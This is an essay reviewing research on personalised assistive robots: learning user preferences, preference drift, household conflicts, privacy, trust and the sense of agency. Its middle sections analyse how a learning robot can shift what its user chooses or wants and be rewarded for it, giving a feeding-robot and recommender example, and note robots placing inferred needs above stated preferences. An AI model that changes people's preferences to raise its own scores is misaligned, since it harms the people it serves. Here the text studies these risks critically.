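Ma and colleagues ran two small tests with six real people. In one, the participants recorded their activities for five days, and the simulated robot tried to help with those activities. In the other, they took the language model's place and typed their choices. In both tests, the robot scored about as well as it had with the simulated people. The second test was probably easier than real life, because participants recalled their usual routine instead of living through the day.

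COOPERA does not test preference drift. The simulated people do different things from day to day, but their traits and habits stay the same, so the robot improves by learning more about them.

### Learning which jobs a person hands over

*PARAssist* learns which jobs a user would rather leave to the robot by comparing the tasks they do themselves with the ones they ask for help with. A vision-language model rates every task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down, lifting and memory. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then uses these ratings to estimate how likely the user is to want help.

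This is useful when a request is vague. If the user says "help me with the laundry", the robot lists possible tasks and scores each one:

overall score = relevance to the situation × chance that the user wants help with it

Suppose fetching a shirt from the top of the dryer has a relevance of 0.7 and picking up a sock has 0.8. For someone who usually asks for help with high shelves, the chances might be 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying relevance by chance gives the shirt 0.63 and the sock 0.24, so the robot offers to fetch the shirt.

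The researchers tested this with videos of three invented users. The first asked for help with reaching up, the second with bending and the third with heavy lifting. Each then made the same request about the laundry. With the personal model, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions both fitted the user's pattern and helped to start the washing machine in 9, 10 and 10 of the ten trials for each user, respectively. Without it, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 trials for the first user and 6 for the third. A general model can infer what laundry involves but has no information about a particular user's physical limitations. The robot took about a minute to produce its suggestions. Less reasoning cut this to about 20 seconds but gave somewhat worse results.

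*PARAssist* deals with change by training only on data from the past seven days. If the user's shoulder heals and they start reaching up again, their old requests drop out of the training data within a week. But a task that happens once a fortnight also drops out before it recurs. The system may also keep an old pattern going, because it treats the tasks users accept as new examples of what they want help with. Someone who lets the robot fetch a shirt because it offered, rather than because their shoulder hurts, will get more such offers.

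No real users have tried the system yet. The researchers gave each invented user a clear pattern, and the robot found it, but real people may not divide up their chores so consistently.

### How much real preferences drift

The evidence from real users is thin, and most of it concerns their first hours or weeks with a device. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* is the most useful source because its six blind participants came back over three weeks. They began by exploring what the navigation robot could do and later used its functions for specific purposes. They increasingly let the robot speak to other people in noisy or crowded places, but still did this themselves in quieter ones. This looks like people discovering what they want from an unfamiliar machine, and is weaker evidence that settled preferences keep changing. The paper also cites work on other technologies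 in which early enthusiasm gave way to stable use.

Similarly, a participant in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025) could imagine that, once the novelty of steering the arm by hand had worn off, they would rather have it fetch a friend's drink efficiently. This was only a prediction, and the researchers call for longer trials at home.

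Ratings can change even if preferences do not. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of a walking exoskeleton, people rated the device as more comfortable and natural in the last trial than in the first, whichever walking pattern it used. They showed no significant preference for the personalised pattern. If the robot had updated itself between those trials, the improvement might have been mistaken for an effect of the updates, when it came from users getting used to the device.

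If preferences change fastest at the beginning, a robot could learn quickly for the first few weeks and then slow down. That would resemble a long calibration period more than the lifelong updating that Newman argues for. Illness, recovery and ageing can still change preferences later, and they are common among people who use assistive robots. But these often affect many preferences at once, so a carer or therapist could tell the robot to start learning quickly again.

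Drift would be hard to measure because people are inconsistent. In the table-setting study, a copy of one of a person's own tables missed the 0.05 mark 41% of the time, even though the person had set all five within about 20 minutes. Two tables set a month apart would therefore differ even if the person's taste had not changed. If tables from the same day matched 59% of the time and tables a month apart matched 50%, a study would need roughly 480 independent comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The studies with repeated visits have had far fewer participants than that.

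A robot that mistook this inconsistency for drift would be annoying as well as wrong. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a study in which 34 people had ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, did not adapt, or mixed the two. People valued stable learning that they could correct, and they judged the assistant partly by whether it became more predictable. A robot that moved the forks every time its owner set the table slightly differently would not become more predictable.

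In the cup example, if more than about 8% of users changed their minds, a robot that learned once and then stopped did worse than one that forgot everything overnight. No study has measured what percentage of users change their minds about any item in a real kitchen. In the closing chapter, Newman calls for researchers to record how people do these chores at home, how strongly they hold their preferences, and how those preferences change as a robot does more of the work.

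## Whether following a person's behaviour serves their values

Even a complete record of how someone does their chores would show only what they do, and people often act against their own considered wishes. A robot could therefore predict its user's behaviour almost perfectly and still not serve what they value. It might also change the behaviour it is learning from, or follow one member of a household in ways that disadvantage another.

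### Momentary wants and considered values

Newman gives the example of someone who wants to be safe but rides a motorcycle without a helmet. A robot that had learned from this person's morning routine would leave the helmet on the shelf. Newman accepts that learning only from behaviour favours such momentary wants, and so may serve people poorly when their higher values matter more or are hard to act on.

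People who need an assistive arm can find it hard to act on their values, so their behaviour can be a poor guide to what they value. Suppose someone would love to cook but heats up ready meals every evening because cooking exhausts them. A robot that learns from their behaviour will infer a preference for ready meals and get very good at serving them, when it was supposed to make cooking easier.

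The robot would learn about the wish to cook from the interviews that Newman recommends alongside observation, but interviews do not settle what it should do when the two sources disagree. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Ordering the food would abandon the plan she made to protect herself, but refusing would overrule an adult about her own dinner. The assistant cannot tell from the request alone whether she has lapsed or changed her mind.

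*Responsible Personalisation* warns that robots in dementia care or rehabilitation may put the needs they infer above the preferences people state, and that doing this repeatedly can gradually change who people expect to make the decisions. In the helmet example, the robot could bring the helmet along with the motorcycle keys and let the rider leave it behind, but because of this risk, the example does not justify a robot that refuses to hand over the keys.

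For much household work, the gap between wants and values hardly matters. Few people, for example, keep their bowls in one place but think on reflection that they should keep them in another. The objection is much stronger for food, exercise and medication, where a person's habits may be what they are trying to change.

### When help changes the choice

A robot that helps before anyone asks may influence what the person chooses. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, tested this with 99 people, who each chose a sweet to keep from one of three bins. An unobtrusive eye tracker recorded where they looked, and software ranked the bins by how much they looked at each, giving recent glances more weight. After five seconds, a robot arm moved towards the predicted favourite for a third of the participants, moved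 towards the predicted least favourite for another third, and stayed still for the rest. Participants then pressed a button to choose, and the arm handed them that bin. The researchers called the study a "handover game" and did not ask people what they intended to pick, since the question might have affected the choice.

When the arm moved towards the predicted favourite bin, 42% of people chose it, compared with 33% when the arm stayed still. The difference was not significant (p = 0.612), and neither was the effect of moving towards the least favourite (p = 0.751). However, the study had 33 people in each group and would have needed about 450 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 42% and 33%. The prediction was also no better than guessing among three bins, since it matched only 33% of choices when the arm stayed still, so the arm must often have moved towards a bin that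 wasn't the person's real favourite.

The comments suggest the arm did affect some people. One participant said they changed their choice because they felt the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin. Another briefly considered choosing a different sweet when the arm moved to the one they wanted. If some people follow the robot and others resist it, their reactions will partly cancel out in an average.

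Influencing a choice is not the same as changing a preference, but a learning robot may confuse the two. Suppose someone wants the red mug on 60% of mornings and the blue one on 40%. The arm always starts towards the red mug, and on a quarter of the mornings when the user wants the blue one, they give in. They now take the red mug on 70% of mornings:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

If the robot responds to this record by helping more forcefully, and the user gives in to it half of the time, the figure rises to 80%. The robot's predictions become more accurate, although the user wants the blue mug as often as before. Newman and colleagues recommend that robots model the effect of their own help. A robot could also occasionally hold back to see what the user does unprompted.

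Carroll and colleagues analyse the harder case in which the preference itself changes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning keeps θ, what the person wants, fixed. Their model lets the robot's actions change it:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, robot's action)

The same action can earn a different reward depending on whether we evaluate it by the person's preferences before or after they changed. For example, a recommender system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, who then welcomes the material he used to reject.

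Similar numbers can describe a feeding robot. Suppose a woman likes to steer the spoon herself. The first time the robot takes over a meal, she scores it −100. By the next meal she is used to being fed, and scores it +100. If the robot holds back, the meal scores 0 and she goes back to wanting to steer. When the robot takes over for n meals in a row, the scores she gives at the time add up to

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

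The total is positive from the third meal on and reaches 2,800 after 30 meals. The same 30 meals score −3,000 by the standard she started with.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, which differ in whose judgement counts. Applied to the feeding robot, they give these results:

| Whose judgement counts | What the feeding robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
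| Hers at each meal | Takes over | Rewards the robot for changing her |
| Hers after the last meal | Takes over, even for one meal | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Hers at the start | Holds back | Can hold her to an old wish |
| Hers as it would have developed without the robot | Holds back | Rules out changes for the better that need the robot's help |
| Hers at each meal, as long as the robot does not alter how her wishes develop | Holds back | May leave the robot little it can do |
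| Hers at the present meal, with no planning ahead | Holds back | Misses later harm |
| One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone must decide what she should want |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the help worse than inaction | Holds back | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each of the eight either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

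Using her judgement at the start works badly if she has just spent a month in hospital being fed. The robot would go on feeding her, and if she began to reach for the spoon, it would have a reason to discourage her. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They note that retraining the reward model from time to time may not fix it, because someone who has settled into the new arrangement may ask for it to continue. Continual personalisation has the same weakness, since it updates the robot from wishes that the robot may already have changed.

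A robot gains from changing its user mainly when it plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a robot maximising its total score over a long enough period will change a person if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged one ever could. SARI and BLR-HAC do not plan in this way, but they could still change people as a side effect. For example, an arm that always completes the last few centimetres of a grasp might please its user every day while the user's own skill declined.

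The analysis relies on invented examples in which the designer knows every θ, so it does not show how often assistive robots change what people want. Not all influence is harmful, since someone in rehabilitation may hope the robot will get them to enjoy using their arm again. The incentives of the company selling the robot may matter more than those in the algorithm. A company that measured success by hours of use would benefit from users who could no longer manage without its robot.

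### Households that disagree

Assistive value alignment requires a robot to carry out the person's preference. Newman points out that a robot cannot satisfy two people who share a kitchen and disagree about how to load the dishwasher, and leaves the problem to future research.

Learning from corrections can make a disagreement between residents harder to see. Suppose one resident keeps moving the bowls to the bottom shelf and another keeps moving them back to the top. A robot that switches after every correction will follow whoever moved the bowls last. Unless it records who made each correction, the corrections will look like those of a single user who keeps changing their mind.

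In care, the person giving help and the person receiving it may disagree. Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, gives the example of a caregiver who wants a patient to exercise more while the patient resists. Civit's framework treats each person's reasons and the robot's observations as arguments for or against a decision. Every argument has a starting weight, and the software uses these weights to calculate how strong the case for each decision is.

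A simplified version just adds and subtracts. Suppose the caregiver's reason for exercising now, that it keeps the shoulder mobile, has a weight of 0.7. The patient's objection that it hurts has a weight of 0.5, and the robot's observation that the patient slept badly has a weight of 0.3. The total is

0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1

so the robot waits. If the caregiver points out that the sleep sensor was faulty, the robot drops that argument. The total rises to 0.2 and the robot suggests exercising. Nobody has to retrain a model, and both people can see which reason decided the matter and challenge it.

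The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Civit proposes a method that converts each user's ranking of the arguments into numbers. A ranking puts one person's reasons in order, but it does not show whether the caregiver's most important reason should outweigh the patient's. Someone has to decide how much say each of them gets, and the robot cannot learn this by watching either of them. So far, Civit has tested the framework theoretically and on one use case, in which a robot assesses frailty in older adults, and studies with users are still to come.

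A robotic arm attached to one person's wheelchair raises the problem less often, because it is usually clear whom the arm serves. A caregiver may have good reason to object to what that person eats, but is unlikely to have good reason to object to how they like to hold the fork.

### The record a learning robot keeps

To learn someone's habits, a robot has to keep a detailed record of them. This could include where they look, how their muscles respond, which shelf they can no longer reach and when they get up at night. A record of the jobs someone has started handing over also reveals their declining health. *Responsible Personalisation* notes that keeping such records indefinitely increases the risk to privacy and can tie the robot to an outdated picture of its user. The paper therefore treats forgetting as a useful function. Privacy and accuracy are partly compatible, because a robot that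 discards old evidence has less to leak and can follow a changed preference more easily.

Much of the learning can stay in the home, since BLR-HAC's grids and SARI's recordings are small. Data is harder to keep private when the robot depends on a large model that a company hosts. In Newman's tests on simulated tables, DegustaBot did best with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A household using it this way would send OpenAI pictures of its dinner table.

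Federated learning is a partial remedy for robots that need to learn from many homes. Each robot trains on its own data and sends only the changes in its model's parameters to a server, which combines the changes from all the robots into a shared model for them to download. Casado (2024), in *Towards Privacy-Aware and Personalised Assistive Robots*, describes a smart wheelchair that learned this way from several users' driving. It got through doors and around obstacles more successfully and efficiently than the alternatives.

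Federated learning works less well when people differ or change, the same conditions that make personalisation attractive. According to Casado, common methods can lose up to 25% of their performance when the data change over time. A single shared model may also suit nobody very well, so Casado is working on methods that group similar users and then adapt the model to each person. The shared parameter changes may reveal something about the data behind them. Keeping data in the home does not protect it from other people who live or work there, such as a relative who looks through a month of someone's corrections.

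Consent is a weak safeguard in this setting. Casado cites research in which people said they worried about privacy but willingly shared information in return for a personalised service. Someone who cannot eat without the robot is even less able to refuse.

*Responsible Personalisation* also warns that too much help can erode autonomy, so that people gradually lose the ability, opportunity or motivation to act for themselves. This is hard to detect because it often looks like success. Many studies of shared autonomy count less steering as an improvement, which is reasonable for someone whose hand tires quickly but may harm someone trying to keep the use of that hand. The harm may also appear only when the robot breaks down or is taken away. But the evidence for lasting harm is thin. The review relies largely on work in other fields and on individual cases, such as a care-home resident who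 refused to sleep without a robotic seal. It adds that researchers may have studied the benefits of personalised robots more than the risks.

A biased model of the user can also persist despite a great deal of new data. Suppose a robot assumes that a 75-year-old woman cannot reach the top shelf, so it always fetches things from there. It never sees her reach, so its record fits the assumption. Tests of how well it predicts her behaviour would not reveal the mistake. To discover it, the robot has to ask her, or sometimes wait long enough for her to reach for something herself.

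A fixed policy could contain the same stereotype and would never correct it. Newman uses a version of this point to argue for personalisation: people whose preferences are rare in the training data get the worst help at first, so they have the most to gain from a robot that learns from what they do. This is a good argument as long as the robot lets them show what they can do.

### Comparing robots that adapt with robots that do not

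Few experiments have tested whether people do better with a robot that adopts their values. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran two, with 54 students in total. Participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, software advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Doing so took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it cost 5 health points. The right choice depends on w, the weight a person gives to health as opposed to time:

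reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

The advisers that learned used Bayes' rule to estimate w from the participant's choices. Everyone tried three advisers, in varied order. The first did no learning and assumed that the participant shared its own weights. Another learned the participant's w in order to predict what they would do, but went on giving advice based on its own. The last adopted the participant's w as its own. In the first experiment, learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants, and in the second it started with every value of w equally likely. The averages were:

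| Adviser | Trust (0 to 1) | Times people followed the advice (of 40) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With earlier data (30 people)** | | | |
| Does not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Learns but keeps its own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Adopts the participant's weights | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| **Without earlier data (24 people)** | | | |
| Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learns but keeps its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
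| Adopts the participant's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Without earlier data, people trusted the adapting adviser significantly more and followed its advice more often. They also found it less frustrating and thought they had performed better. With earlier data, adapting brought no benefit, and participants were significantly less willing to rely on the adapting adviser than on the one that did not learn (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it less predictable.

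The performance score is the most relevant result for value alignment. It combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand, so it roughly measures whether the outcome served what they said they valued. Adapting made no significant difference to it in either experiment. There may have been an improvement in the second, but the scores varied too much to detect it with 24 participants.

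Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that participants acted in much the same way whichever adviser they had because they usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The adaptive adviser learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway, and they trusted it more for agreeing with them. A robot arm that does part of the work has more influence over the result, so personalisation might improve performance there. But trust is poor evidence that a robot serves someone's values.

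The results also support using a good general model. In the experiment with earlier data, the adviser that did not learn earned at least as much trust as the adapting adviser did in the experiment without earlier data. This comparison is loose because the experiments had different participants. All the participants were students at one university, and people in this task mostly care more about health than time. Bhat and Shi expect personalisation to matter more in a more varied population, which seems likely for people who need assistive arms.

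In simulations, Bhat and colleagues found that differences in values reduced trust much more when 70% of sites contained a threat than when 30% did. If the same is true at home, a robot that misjudges how carefully someone wants it to carry hot soup will lose more trust than one that misjudges where they keep the bowls.

In another simulated case, an adviser with exactly the same values as a person did not earn their trust. Suppose a very cautious person has w = 0.9, each loss is 10, and 30% of sites contain a threat. Ignoring any advance warning from a drone, sending in the armoured robot gives a weighted loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 at every site. Going without it gives a weighted loss of 9 at a site with a threat, or 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 on average across all sites. The armoured robot is therefore the better choice on average, but it wastes time at the 70% of sites without a threat. The simulated people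 judged each piece of advice by its outcome, so they lost trust in the adviser.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that it might sometimes be better to match a person's values only partly. That might protect trust, but it would give a cautious person riskier advice than they want. It seems better to explain why a precaution was sensible even when it turned out to be unnecessary.

### Control as one of the things people value

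Some people value doing a task themselves, and a robot that correctly predicts their goal can still take that away. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* reports a drop in people's sense of agency even though the robot had correct information about which object each participant had to grasp, so wrong predictions cannot explain the drop.

Participants who felt more in control also tended to move the arm along a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers varied the robot's share, and a larger share both shortened the path and reduced the sense of agency, so the correlation does not prove that anyone has to accept a longer path to feel in control. Some participants kept close to the shortest path when the robot's share was large and still rated their agency above neutral.

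The paper proposes that the robot monitor part of this feeling by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. In the earlier example, where a person steers straight ahead while the cup is ahead and to the left, this angle is 15 degrees at a blending weight of 0.4 and 26 degrees at 0.69. In the study, larger angles tended to go with a weaker sense of agency.

This gives supporters of personalisation a promising argument. A robot that had learned the roundabout route someone prefers would command nearly the same motion as they do, so the angle would stay small even if the robot had a large share of the control. The study could not test this because its robot always headed straight for the object.

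In a second part of the study, participants could set the robot's share with a dial whenever they liked. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, and in 20.3% it was around 1. People steered entirely by themselves in 4.7%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of the trials participants didn't change it during the task. The setting may have suited them, or adjusting the dial while steering may have been too much trouble. A robot that learned from these settings could easily mistake the designer's default for the user's preference.

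The researchers warn that disabled people may experience agency differently, so the findings may not apply to those who would use such an arm every day. They plan to repeat the study with people who have limited upper-body mobility.
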